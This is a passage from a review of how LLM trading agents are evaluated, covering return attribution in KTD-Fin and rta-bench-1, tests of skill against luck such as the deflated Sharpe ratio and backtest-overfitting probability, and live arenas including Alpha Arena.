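The regression on daily returns is the better choice when a researcher knows only the account's value, for example because a company keeps its agent's trades secret. It also gives a standard error for alpha. But it estimates one fixed exposure to each factor for the whole period, which suits an agent whose portfolio changes little. The daily attribution requires every holding and data on every stock in the universe, but it tracks exposures as they change and can trace a loss to particular stocks. It therefore suits KTD-Fin better, where some agents replaced their whole portfolio about 50 times a year. A backtest records all the holdings, so a researcher can run both.

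### What the KTD-Fin agents earned

The table shows the split for the ten agents over 548 trading days, in percentage points. Holding the CSI 300 returned 36.9%.

| Model | Compounded return | Common | Style | Selection | Sum of the three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3 | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3 | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 | 36.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0 | 42.5 | 15.5 | −4.7 | 53.3 |
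| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8 | 35.0 | 16.6 | +0.2 | 51.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.3 | 29.6 | 26.4 | −7.4 | 48.6 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 21.9 | 29.5 | 17.5 | −13.7 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3 | 38.3 | 23.6 | −38.5 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.4 | 38.5 | 23.1 | −43.0 | 18.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6 | 39.5 | 27.5 | −61.9 | 5.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2 | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 | −23.7 |

Qwen3.6-Plus earned more than twice as much as the index, but none of its profit came from stock selection. Of its 70.3 points of return, the common return contributed 41.8 and styles contributed 29.2, while stock selection subtracted 0.7. GPT-5.5 ranks second by compounded return but only sixth by selection. Five agents beat the index, but only Claude Opus 4.7 had a positive selection alpha. That alpha was 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, and Zhu and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

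In *AI cannot pick stocks*, Klement (2026) concludes from these results that AI is still some way from improving stock picking. That conclusion is fair for these ten models, but they were given only the prices and trading volumes of large Chinese companies.

Each agent's exposures alone would have earned it between 47 and 71 points. The worst agents fell so far behind because of their stock selection, and trading costs may explain part of that shortfall. The four agents with the lowest selection alphas also traded the most. At KTD-Fin's average charge, their trades cost about 16 to 22 points over the test, which equals between a quarter and just over half of their negative selection alphas. The published formula has no separate term for costs, so it is unclear whether the selection column includes them.

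The sums in the last column differ from the compounded returns partly because adding daily returns ignores compounding. A gain of 1% a day for 50 days adds up to 50 points but grows the account by 64%. For Qwen3.6-Plus, compounding explains nearly all of the difference. With the volatility its Sharpe ratio implies, 70 points of daily returns compound to about 85%.

GPT-5.5's gap is too large for that explanation. By the same calculation, its compounded return of 61.3% corresponds to daily returns that sum to about 55 points, but the reported sum is 36.9. The compounded figure comes from the median seed, while the sum is an average over seeds, so one poor run may have pulled the average down. The attribution also uses the previous day's weights, so a stock bought at Tuesday's open first counts in Wednesday's return. Zhu and colleagues don't report how much each choice contributes to the gap.

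### Simpler models on the same data

The eighteen conventional machine-learning models in KTD-Fin were trained on the same nine characteristics that the attribution uses as styles. Fourteen of them beat the index, compared with five of the ten language-model agents. The best returned 86.6%, only slightly more than Qwen3.6-Plus, but its maximum drawdown was 7.4%, compared with 24.5% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Twelve had a higher Sharpe ratio than any language-model agent.

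The conventional models and the language models both tended to pick stocks close to their highest price of the past year. The conventional models also tended to pick stocks with low volatility, while the language models bought volatile stocks whose prices had recently moved.

Zhu and colleagues don't separate the conventional models' returns into exposure and stock selection, so the models' success doesn't show that they selected stocks better. These models learned from style characteristics, so much of their profit probably came from exposure too. They are still a useful comparison, because an investor who wants these exposures can get them without paying for a language model.

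### Alpha in rta-bench-1

The next table gives the average return (%) of each model's blind runs in rta-bench-1, with its annual four-factor alpha (%) in brackets. The trend rule buys and sells when a stock's moving averages cross.

| | 2026 (rising market) | 2022 (falling market) | 2020 (crash and rebound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8 (+3.5) | −3.7 (−3.0) | 0.9 (−8.4) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3 (−1.6) | −8.4 (−8.9) | 13.7 (−9.2) |
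| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 (−1.2) | −5.3 (−1.0) | 16.9 (−2.3) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1 (+1.8) | 0.4 (−0.5) | 25.4 (+3.6) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4 (−3.2) | 1.4 (0.0) | 7.4 (−2.6) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 (−8.7) | −1.6 (+2.7) | 10.6 (+7.7) |
| Trend rule | 19.0 | −5.9 | 67.4 |
| SPY | 12.1 | −18.6 | 17.2 |

None of the 91 runs, named or blind, had a significant alpha. With only a year of daily returns, a single run's alpha must be very large to be detected ("Telling skill from luck: runs, sample length and number of attempts"), so the average over all runs is more informative. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. The agents' choices therefore had no measurable benefit and may have reduced their returns.

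Exposure accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. Wang calculates this share from the size of each part of the return, whether it is a gain or a loss, so it is not a share of the profit. For example, if the market contributed +8 points, growth −3 and alpha −2, exposure (market plus growth) would account for 11 of 13 points, or 85%.

The trend rule made more money than every agent in 2026 and 2020. In 2022 it lost 5.9%, and five of the six models did better on average. The rule makes no forecast and needs no language model, so an agent that trails it is hard to justify. But the rule's returns don't prove that following trends is a skill. Wang reports no alpha for it, and its 67.4% return in 2020 came from trading a list of companies that went on to succeed. It is also the best of five textbook rules; the other four returned between −6.5% and 4.9% in 2026, and a researcher could not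 have known in advance which one would win.

The right benchmark depends on which assets the agent is allowed to hold. *PortBench* (2026) tests agents that manage a mix of assets against six classical portfolios, including equal weights, 60% stocks and 40% bonds, and the mix with the lowest expected volatility. These are fairer benchmarks than a stock index for an agent that can move money into bonds.

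### Comparing each trade with random choices

A run has one return but often more than a hundred trades, and a researcher can compare each trade with what a random choice would have earned. Suppose an agent buys a bank's shares, and they beat SPY by 1% over the next five days. If the other banks on the list beat SPY by 2% on average, the agent would have done better by picking a bank at random.

Wang applied this test to 9,101 buys and sells as follows:

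1. Measure how much the stock beat SPY over the five trading days after the order filled. For a sale, reverse the sign, since the agent gains by avoiding a stock that falls behind.
2. Average these results over the run.
3. Replace the stock in each decision with a random other stock from the same sector, keeping the day and the direction, and compute the average again.
4. Repeat the replacement 1,000 times and find the percentile of the agent's real average among the random ones.

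An agent without skill would land at the 50th percentile on average. The 91 runs averaged the 54th. Seven were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, compared with the four or five expected at each end by chance. The agent's picks and the random picks come from the same list on the same days, so neither a rising market nor hindsight in how the list was compiled gives the agent an advantage.

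Wang also replaced all the stocks in each portfolio with random ones, keeping the daily weights. On average, the agents' returns ranked at the 48th percentile when the replacements came from the same sector and at the 55th when they came from any sector. The agents' choice of sectors may have helped slightly, but their choice of stocks within those sectors did not.

Comparing the bought stocks with the sold ones also helps avoid mistaking the list's strong performance for skill in choosing purchases. Over the 20 trading days after a purchase, the bought stocks beat SPY by 1.01% on average, but the stocks the agents sold went on to beat it by 0.94%, since most of the list did well.

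*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) records daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026. One trading policy buys when a combination of the three models favours a stock and sells when DeepSeek turns against it. The paper compares only the sales with random choices. Of the policy's 53 sales with a known outcome, 58.5% were followed by a fall in the stock's price over the next month or so, compared with 51.4% for random stocks on the same dates. Random sales would do at least that well 16% of the time, so the policy may have chosen its sales well, but this sample can't show it.

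### Taking the headlines away

The five models that traded regularly in rta-bench-1 all preferred stocks with positive news. To test whether the news helped them, Wang changed only the headlines in the prompt. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash each traded the three periods blind, with three seeds per period, giving 18 runs to compare with the originals.

In one version, the agents got no headlines. In the other, each stock with news got another company's headlines, rewritten under the stock's own alias. The second version keeps the amount and style of the news the same, so any difference has to come from what the headlines reported about the company.

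| Change | Effect on the return, in points | Effect on the five-day result per trade, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No headlines | −0.3 (−3.4 to +2.7) | +0.09 (−0.08 to +0.24) |
| Another company's headlines | −2.2 (−5.3 to +1.1) | +0.15 (−0.05 to +0.38) |

Neither change made a significant difference, although the agents gave news as the reason for 29% of their original trades. The intervals in brackets don't rule out a modest benefit, with correct headlines raising returns by up to about 5 points per period compared with wrong ones.

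The headlines hardly affected sales either. The agents sold 31.4% of the holdings that had recent bad news, and 31.2% when Wang hid the headlines, presumably because prices had already fallen. Hiding the headlines made the agents' worst five-day loss 0.8 points larger, but replacing them with another company's headlines did not change it significantly. If the headlines reduced risk at all, their content seems to have mattered little.

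Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in StockBench and reached the opposite conclusion, that news and company fundamentals both help. Kimi-K2's return fell from 1.9% to 1.4% without news, and to 0.6% when they also removed fundamentals. GPT-OSS-120B returned −1.2% with or without news, and −3.4% without news or fundamentals.

These differences are too small to support that conclusion. Kimi-K2's returns had a standard deviation of 1.7 points between runs of the same test, and removing the news lowered its return by only 0.5 points. GPT-OSS-120B's return with full information is listed as −0.9%, −0.4% and −1.2% in different tables of the same paper. Wang's experiment is more reliable because it covers three markets and pairs every run with its original. However, its result applies only to two models that trade at the next open, when most of the price reaction to a headline is over.

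### Which factors to subtract

Alpha depends on which factors the researcher subtracts. The calls made by Zhang's policy had an alpha of 4.90% per 20 trading days when measured against the Nasdaq 100 alone. After Zhang subtracted five standard factors and momentum, the alpha was −0.67%, with an interval from −4.44% to +3.09%. The added factors may not explain the whole drop, because the factor data ended in September and the second figure therefore excludes the sell-off of October and November. Only the calls Zhang made by hand kept a significantly positive alpha.

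Leaving out a factor can make exposure to it look like skill. Li and colleagues subtracted only the market's return in their FINSABER tests. FinAgent had an alpha of 6.57% when it traded stocks that had recently risen, but this was not significant, and a momentum factor would probably have explained some of it. KTD-Fin adjusts for nine styles but not for industries, so a successful bet on banks would count as stock selection.

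Other studies, such as *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026), report that language models can predict returns. In that study, a model scores how attractive each stock is, and repeated queries give almost the same scores. This consistency rules out random answers, but a model that always gives high scores to volatile stocks would be just as consistent. To show stock selection, the scores must still predict returns after the researcher subtracts the part explained by volatility and other style factors.

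### Timing the market

Moving in and out of the market at the right moments is also a skill, but an attribution can count the gains from it as market exposure. Suppose the market rises 10% in one month and falls 10% in the next, and an agent holds an index fund in the first month and cash in the second. Ignoring compounding, the agent earns 10% while the market earns nothing. A daily attribution that tracks how much the agent has invested assigns all 10 points to the common return, leaving a selection alpha of zero. A regression with a fixed beta produces a beta of about 0.5 and an alpha of about 10 points over the two months, although the agent picked no individual stocks.

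Researchers should therefore report timing separately. Wang does this for an experiment in which three models followed four risk rules, such as holding more cash in uncertain markets. The rules raised the sum of daily returns by 9.0 points. The average share of the portfolio held in stocks contributed 4.6 points, the timing of those holdings 3.7 and the choice of stocks 1.0. When Wang repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Luna and more seeds, the same rules lowered the sum by 6.5 points, with timing accounting for 2.2 points of the loss. The first result therefore does not prove that the agents could time the market.

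The measured exposure also depends on how a researcher scores trades. Zhang's policy has a market beta of 0.69 when each call counts equally and 1.63 when the calculation uses the money actually invested. The first method treats every sale as a bet against the stock, although the policy was only selling shares it owned, so an investor would have carried the higher risk. Under the second method, two stocks, Micron and AMD, together earned slightly more than the policy's entire profit.

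### Large companies only

Neither benchmark shows how agents would do with small companies. Thousands of investors follow the stocks in rta-bench-1 and the CSI 300, so they usually notice a headline about one of them quickly. Small companies' share prices react to news more slowly, which could let an agent earn more, but wider spreads and greater market impact would make each trade more expensive.

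## Telling skill from luck: runs, sample length and number of attempts

Chance can affect an agent's measured return or alpha in three ways. A language model's output is partly random, so the same agent can trade differently on the same days. Prices followed only one of the many paths they could have taken. And a researcher who tries several versions of an agent and reports the best one will often be reporting a lucky one.

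### How far two runs of one agent differ

In rta-bench-1, Wang compared 54 pairs of runs that used the same model and period but different seeds. The two runs in a pair ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the average blind returns of the best and worst models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

Small differences between runs grow over time. Suppose the agent buys a chip maker's shares in the first week of one run but not in the other. A week later, the two prompts list different holdings and cash balances, so the model faces a different decision in each run and the portfolios drift further apart.

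The seed in rta-bench-1 sets the aliases in blind runs, but the aliases are probably not the main cause of the differences in returns. Wang also repeated 24 runs with the same seed, and the returns still differed from the originals by 5.4 points on average, though small changes to the code may explain part of that. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026), a test of how consistently models trade bitcoin, points out that tiny rounding differences can change a model's answers even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness.

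One lucky run can make a model look better than it is, even on a multiple-choice test. In *Backtrader-Bench* (2026), which asks questions about trading, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.7% in one run but averaged 64.3% over ten.

If repeated returns follow a bell curve, an average gap of 5.2 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. The difference between two models' averages, with n runs each, then has a standard error of 4.6 × √(2/n). The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and researchers usually want a difference of at least two standard errors before they call it significant.

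| Runs per model | Smallest significant difference in return |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 points |
| 3 | 7.5 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 4.1 points |
| 20 | 2.9 points |

The three Claude models had only one blind run each in 2026. Even if all three were equally good, their best and worst runs would end about 7.8 points apart on average. The 8.7-point gap among all six models is therefore weak evidence that any of them trades better than another.

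Fewer runs are enough to rank models when their results differ more. *Business Arena* (2026) had 15 models manage a simulated shop ten times each. Splitting each model's runs into two groups of five gave two rankings with an average correlation of 0.898, and the same three models led both rankings in 98.7% of the splits. But every run used the same simulated world, so the ranking might change in a different one.

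### Why more runs do not add market history

In rta-bench-1, agents traded through 2020 in sixteen blind runs, and every run included the same crash. The agents sold as prices fell and missed much of the rebound. If the market had kept falling through April, the same sales would have looked like good judgement. Another hundred runs would give a more precise estimate of how the agents perform in this crash, but no evidence of how they would perform in one without a quick rebound.

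The two sources of error add up as follows:

error² = market error² + run error² / number of runs

Suppose market luck moves an agent's yearly return relative to its comparator by 10 points, and the model's randomness moves it by 4.6. The total error is 11.0 points with one run and 10.1 with ten, and no number of runs can bring it below 10. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend estimating market uncertainty separately, from the time series of returns.

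Papers often report only the variation between runs. *EvolveTrade* (2026), for example, reports a Sharpe ratio of 1.55 ± 0.14 for one of its comparison agents in January 2025, where the 0.14 is the variation across three runs. But market movements alone give a Sharpe ratio measured over one month a standard error of about 3.5, so an agent with no skill could easily have scored 1.55.

### How many years a result needs

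Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give the standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio, SR, measured over y years with q returns a year:

standard error = √((1 + SR² / 2q) / y)

With 252 daily returns a year, SR² / 2q is close to zero, so the standard error is about 1 / √y, or about 1 after one year and 0.5 after four. The formula assumes independent returns that follow a bell curve, but it agrees well with real runs. Across 26 entries on the rta-bench-1 leaderboard, the 95% interval of the Sharpe ratio had a median width of 3.9, or about two standard errors on each side.

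| True Sharpe ratio | Years until it equals two standard errors | Years for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 32 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 8 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 2 |

The periods in the last column are longer because a measured ratio is as likely to fall below the true ratio as above it. An agent with a true ratio of 0.5 has only a 50% chance of a significant result after 16 years.

An agent can show skill sooner by making more independent trades, because they raise its Sharpe ratio. If each trade has the same small edge, 100 times as many independent trades raise the yearly ratio tenfold and cut the time needed by a factor of 100. This is why, as Gencay points out, a high-frequency trading firm can demonstrate its skill within months. An agent that trades a few large stocks once a week makes far fewer independent trades. Recording its account every hour instead of every day doesn't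 make up for this, because q, the number of returns recorded per year, hardly affects the standard error.

The same arithmetic applies to alpha. A typical run in rta-bench-1 covers about a year and has a standard error of 7.2% for its yearly alpha, so the alpha would have to exceed about 14% to be significant. For an alpha of 3%, the number of years must satisfy

2 × 7.2 / √y = 3

which gives y = (14.4 / 3)², or about 23 years. Most investors would be delighted with an extra 3% a year, and a one-year test would almost never detect it. The absence of a significant alpha in any single run is therefore weak evidence against an edge of that size.

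Wang's average over all 91 runs is much more precise ("Separating stock selection from market exposure"). Its interval treats the 18 combinations of model and period as independent, rather than the 91 runs, because runs that differ only in their seed are not independent. But the 18 combinations share three market histories, and the models tended to buy similar stocks, those with good news. They may have been lucky or unlucky together, in which case the interval is too narrow.

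Individual trades provide more observations. Across the 9,101 buys and sells in rta-bench-1, the average result relative to SPY after five days was −0.10%, with a 95% interval from −0.30% to 0.09%. This makes an average gain over SPY of more than 0.1% per trade unlikely in these three periods.

Decisions made on the same day share the same market news, so a large number of decisions can still be a small sample. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) replayed 416 real trading situations, all from seven days, with three leading models. On average, each model's choices earned about 264 basis points less than the best available ones, and the models differed by only 1.1 basis points. The replay cost $8.25 with Qwen3.7-Plus and $203.61 with Claude Fable 5. Seven days are too few to show that the models are equally good, but the test gives no reason to pay for a more expensive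 one.

### The best of twelve attempts

Suppose a researcher tries four prompts with three memory settings each, an example from Xu and colleagues. This gives 12 versions of the agent. If none has any skill, their measured Sharpe ratios scatter around zero, and the researcher reports the highest. Bailey and colleagues estimate how high the best of N independent attempts will be on average, in standard errors:

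best(N) ≈ 0.423 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × z(1 − 1/(2.718 × N))

Here z(p) is the value that a standard bell-curve variable stays below with probability p. For 12 attempts, the formula gives 0.423 × 1.38 + 0.577 × 1.87, or about 1.7. With one year of data, the standard error is about 1, so the best of the 12 attempts has an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.7 even if the agent has no skill. With four years of data, the expected best falls to about 0.8. With five years, it reaches 1 if the researcher makes 45 attempts.

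If a researcher runs each of 12 versions five times, choosing the version with the best average is a choice among 12, but choosing the best single run is a choice among 60. If all 60 runs were independent, the expected best would be about 2.3 standard errors. The real figure is lower because runs of the same version on the same days usually resemble each other.

The best of several attempts is a fair measure in fields such as data science, where people can often check several solutions and submit the best, but not in trading, where an investor has to choose an agent before the year begins. The number of attempts can make a large difference to the result. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) cites a test in which agents enter past data-science competitions. The best set-up won a medal in 16.9% of the competitions with one attempt and in 34.1% with eight.

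FinMem is an example of this problem, because Yu and colleagues chose its risk setting by the return in the test period. If three independent settings have no skill, the best of them will have a Sharpe ratio about 0.85 standard errors above zero on average. One standard error was about 1.4 because the test lasted only about half a year, so choosing the best setting could add roughly 1.2 to the Sharpe ratio. The real effect was probably smaller, since all three settings traded the same stocks. Yu and colleagues also ran five trials and a significance test, but Xu and colleagues note that neither corrects for how the setting was chosen.

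### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for the number of attempts. It compares the selected Sharpe ratio with a threshold, the best ratio that luck alone would be expected to produce:

SR₀ = spread × best(N)

DSR = Φ((SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + (kurtosis − 1) / 4 × SR²))

- SR is the selected version's daily Sharpe ratio, before scaling to a year.
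- The spread is the standard deviation of the daily Sharpe ratios of all N attempts.
- T is the number of daily returns.
- Skew and kurtosis describe the shape of the returns. Occasional huge losses lower the result.
- Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability.

For example, suppose the best of 12 versions has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2.0 after one year, and the 12 ratios have a standard deviation of 1.0. The threshold is then 1.7. The selected ratio is about a third of a standard error above it, which gives a deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) of about 0.63, below the usual requirement of 0.95. If the researcher had tested only this version, the threshold would have been zero and the DSR about 0.98, enough to pass.

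A DSR of 0.95 means that an agent whose true Sharpe ratio equals the threshold would score lower than the selected agent 95% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the selected agent has skill.

The number of independent attempts is the hardest input to determine. Two prompts that differ by one word will produce almost the same trades, so they hardly count as two attempts. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* cites a finding that ten agents built on the same language model had the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters. One approach is to group versions whose daily returns move together and count the groups. Counting every version separately usually sets a stricter threshold.

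### The probability of backtest overfitting

Another way to test a selection is to check whether the winner stays ahead on days that played no part in choosing it. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, do this by splitting the recorded returns many times:

1. Put the daily returns of all versions in a table, with one row per day and one column per version.
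2. Cut the rows into an even number of blocks, such as 16.
3. Take half of the blocks and find the version with the highest Sharpe ratio on them.
4. Rank this version among all the others on the remaining blocks.
5. Repeat the last two steps for every way of choosing half of the blocks. With 16 blocks, there are 12,870 ways.

The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the share of splits in which the version that performs best on one half of the data ranks below the median on the other half. If the versions differ only by luck, the PBO will be around 50%. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a strategy when its PBO exceeds 5%. The method reuses recorded returns, so it needs no new model calls.

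With only 12 versions, the ranks are coarse and the estimate is rough. The method is also less reliable when the researcher revises the agent during testing. If the researcher rewrites a prompt in June after seeing the results up to May, the new prompt's returns for January are not a fair test, whichever half of the split they fall in.

| | Deflated Sharpe ratio | Probability of backtest overfitting |
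|---|---|---|
| What it tests | Whether the best result exceeds what luck would produce | Whether the winner keeps its rank on other days |
| Records of the selected version | Daily returns, or their number, skew and kurtosis | Daily returns |
| Records of the other versions | Sharpe ratio of each, and how many were independent | Daily returns of each, on the same dates |

In the 16 studies where the question applied, Xu and colleagues found neither calculation and no other correction for the number of attempts. Readers can't do the calculations themselves, because the published tables of averages leave out most of these records.

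### A search that logs its own attempts

Researchers easily forget failed attempts, so Gencay built a test harness that logs them automatically. The language model composes fixed strategies from approved parts rather than trading day by day, and the harness tests them on large US stocks from 2017 to 2021. Every proposal has to go through the same test function, which adds it to the log. The harness then runs the best strategy on data from 2022 to 2025, which the search never uses.

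| | Sharpe ratio, 2017–2021 | DSR | PBO | Sharpe ratio, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 proposals by GPT-4.1 | 1.69 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Best of 100 proposals by Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.51 | −0.33 |
| Five shorter searches by GPT-4.1 | not listed | 0.15 to 0.29 | not listed | 0.59 to 0.70 |
| Equal amounts of all stocks, chosen in advance | 1.15 | 0.99 | none | 0.60 |

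GPT-4.1's best strategy had a higher Sharpe ratio than the equal-weight portfolio in the first period. But the log held 102 attempts, which put the Sharpe ratio threshold at 1.21. A Sharpe ratio estimated from five years of data has a standard error of about 0.45, so the strategy was only about 1.1 standard errors above the threshold. Its deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) was 0.86, below 0.95. In the second period, the strategy gained 4.7% over four years, while the equal-weight portfolio gained 40.8%.

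The equal-weight portfolio's DSR depends heavily on the number of attempts. It is 0.99 with the portfolio as a single choice made in advance, but would be only 0.45 for the same returns if the portfolio were one of the 102 attempts.

GPT-4.1's winner also shows why a low PBO is not enough. Most of the other proposals lost money, so the winner could keep its high rank without earning much.

The five shorter searches all arrived at similar strategies, which returned between 26% and 33% in the second period. Because all five searches used the same market history, their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be. A Sharpe ratio estimated from four years of data has a standard error of 0.5, so even the best ratio was only 1.4 standard errors above zero.

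Gencay also ran a longer test on 39 exchange-traded funds, choosing strategies on data from 2007 to 2016 and testing them on data from 2017 to 2025. In the second period, SPY had a Sharpe ratio of 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 1.53, and the interval for an equal-weight portfolio of the funds was also entirely above zero. The Sharpe ratio of the agent's best strategy fell from 0.37 in the first period to −0.23 in the second. Its PBO of 0.80, computed from the first period alone, had predicted this failure. A portfolio with random weights gained 23% over the nine years of the second period, so even a profit on unseen data can be luck.

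Gencay concludes that none of the discovered strategies can yet be distinguished from luck. That is a fair reading, but the four-year stock test was very unlikely to distinguish a moderately good strategy from luck. SPY's Sharpe ratio of 0.67 in those years was only about 1.3 standard errors above zero. Passing the test on unseen data also requires only a Sharpe ratio above zero, so an agent that bought SPY in 2017 and held it would have passed.

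### How much to plan for

For a test like rta-bench-1, five runs per model and period are a reasonable minimum. Five runs are enough to distinguish two models whose returns differ by about 6 points, and ten are enough for a difference of about 4 points. These figures apply to two models chosen in advance. Ranking six models involves 15 comparisons, so a few small gaps may look significant by chance.

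With three one-year test periods (one rising, one falling and one with a crash), the standard error of alpha is still about 4.2% a year, so only an alpha above roughly 8% a year would be significant. Showing a smaller alpha requires many more years of data or many independent trades.

The researcher should limit the number of versions, for example to 12, and compare them on a separate development period. The log should record the date, prompt, settings and daily returns of every version, including those that failed, and should state why the search stopped. The researcher then freezes the version with the best average and runs it once on the three final periods.

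Bailey and colleagues object that reserving data this way doesn't account for the number of attempts, and that researchers usually know how the reserved period went. The number of attempts isn't a problem if only one version is tested on the final periods, because the researcher doesn't choose among versions there. Prior knowledge is hard to avoid when the periods include a famous crash like that of 2020. If the researcher changes the prompt after seeing the final results, the new version is another attempt, and it needs either new final periods or a correction for the number of attempts.

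The development stage takes 36 runs, three for each of the 12 versions. Testing the chosen version and one rival five times in each of the three final periods takes another 30. At about 50 decisions a run, the whole plan needs roughly 3,300 model calls.

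## Trading live instead of replaying the past

In a live arena, agents trade in the current market with real or simulated money. Tomorrow's prices don't exist yet, so they can see real company names and search the web without the masks and filters a backtest needs.

Live data can still be wrong, but the usual error is that news arrives late. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) checked a sample of the news summaries in their arena and found seven cases in which the articles were a day or two old. Late news can cause an agent to miss an opportunity, but it doesn't give the agent information from the future.

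*AlphaForgeBench* points out that nobody can rerun a live test to see whether its result holds, because each trading day happens only once. This is the main drawback of trading live. A model released in 2026 can't join an arena that closed in October 2025. It can only replay that period, which its training data may cover. Many live tests are also very short; the real-time run in *PortBench* lasted 12 trading days.

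A benchmark with "live" in its name may still replay past data. *LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell at a fixed price, but its results come from a replay of 2025.

### Arenas with simulated money

| Arena | Live period | Assets | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFund | 24 trading days in 2025 | Five large US stocks | Simulated |
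| Agent Market Arena | August and September 2025 | Tesla, BioMarin, bitcoin, ether | Simulated, no fees |
| LiveTradeBench | 18 August to 24 October 2025 | 15 US stocks, ten Polymarket bets | Simulated, no fees |
| AI-Trader | 2025 | Nasdaq-100 and SSE 50 stocks, ten cryptocurrencies | Simulated |
| Alpha Arena, Season 1 | 18 October to 3 November 2025 | Derivatives on six cryptocurrencies | Real money, fills and fees |
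| Alpha Arena, Season 1.5 | 19 November to early December 2025 | Tokens that track US technology stocks | Real money, fills and fees |

DeepFund was one of the first live tests of AI trading agents. *AlphaForgeBench* reports that even leading models lost money in it, but Qian and colleagues object that the test included only 24 decisions per stock.

Agent Market Arena combined four agent designs with several language models. Each agent chose to buy, sell or hold once a day. The live test ran for two months, according to BestHub's *How Do LLM Trading Agents Perform in a Competitive Market Arena?* In the best-known result, a single agent with GPT-4.1 traded Tesla with a Sharpe ratio of 6.47, compared with 6.00 for holding the stock, but a Sharpe ratio measured over two months has a standard error of about 2.5. The agent also earned less than the stock, 40.8% against 46.9%. On bitcoin, the same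 agent lost 3.3% while the coin gained 0.7%.

Qian and colleagues conclude that an agent's design matters more than its model, but with the design unchanged, the Tesla return ranged from 10.6% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 40.8% with GPT-4.1. Their return formula leaves out costs and multiplies each day's price change by 1 for buy, −1 for sell and 0 for hold. Read literally, the formula gives an agent no return on a day when it holds a rising stock.

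*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 models divide their money among stocks and, separately, among bets on Polymarket, where people trade on events such as a US recession. All 21 made money in stocks, with returns from 1.8% to 6.3%. The results table includes no index fund or equal-weight portfolio, so it doesn't show whether any model beat a passive investor. Only four made money on Polymarket. The simulator moved each portfolio to its new weights at the current price without charging a spread, which probably inflated the Polymarket results most, because agents changed their positions sharply there.

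Yu, Li and You checked whether the agents were guessing by recomputing the returns as if each day's portfolio had taken effect days later. Longer delays lowered the Polymarket returns by about 2%. A two-day delay slightly raised the stock returns, so there is little sign that the agents' daily stock decisions improved them.

Fan and colleagues tested six models in AI-Trader, where agents find their own information with tools. Most had poor returns and controlled risk badly. The agents beat the market more easily in US stocks than in Chinese ones, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the greater liquidity of the US market. The difference could also be due to the particular weeks they tested. They mention no trading fees in their description of the three markets.

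### Alpha Arena's real money

Alpha Arena removes the doubt about fees by sending its models' orders to a live exchange, Hyperliquid, where outsiders can verify the trades. Its organiser, the research lab Nof1, gave six models $10,000 each to trade perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model received prices, indicators and its account details every two to three minutes, but no news.

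The models could use leverage, which means they could hold positions worth more than the money in their accounts. In one trade that Nof1 describes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about $10,260 and bought $67,000 worth of bitcoin. The price rose 2.8% in less than 16 hours, and Claude made about $1,840 before fees, or 18% of its account. If the price had fallen by 2.8% instead, Claude would have lost about as much. With positions this large, a few price moves can decide the ranking.

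The table compares the final returns in Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) with those implied by the balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. ForkLog's balances come from Nof1's founder.

| Model | Return in Sina | Return from ForkLog's balances |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +4.9% | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% | −42.0% |
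| Grok 4 | −45.3% | −57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% | −45.6% |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% | −58.7% |

The sources agree on the two winners but disagree on how much each loser lost and on whether Grok or Gemini did better. Their figures may have been taken from the accounts at different times. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* also puts GPT-5's loss at 63%.

Qwen made 43 trades and Gemini made 238, so fees hurt Gemini more. Nof1 had seen the same problem before the launch, when early agents took tiny profits that fees wiped out. It rewrote the prompt to encourage fewer, larger trades and introduced leverage. All six models got the same prompt, which may have suited some better than others.

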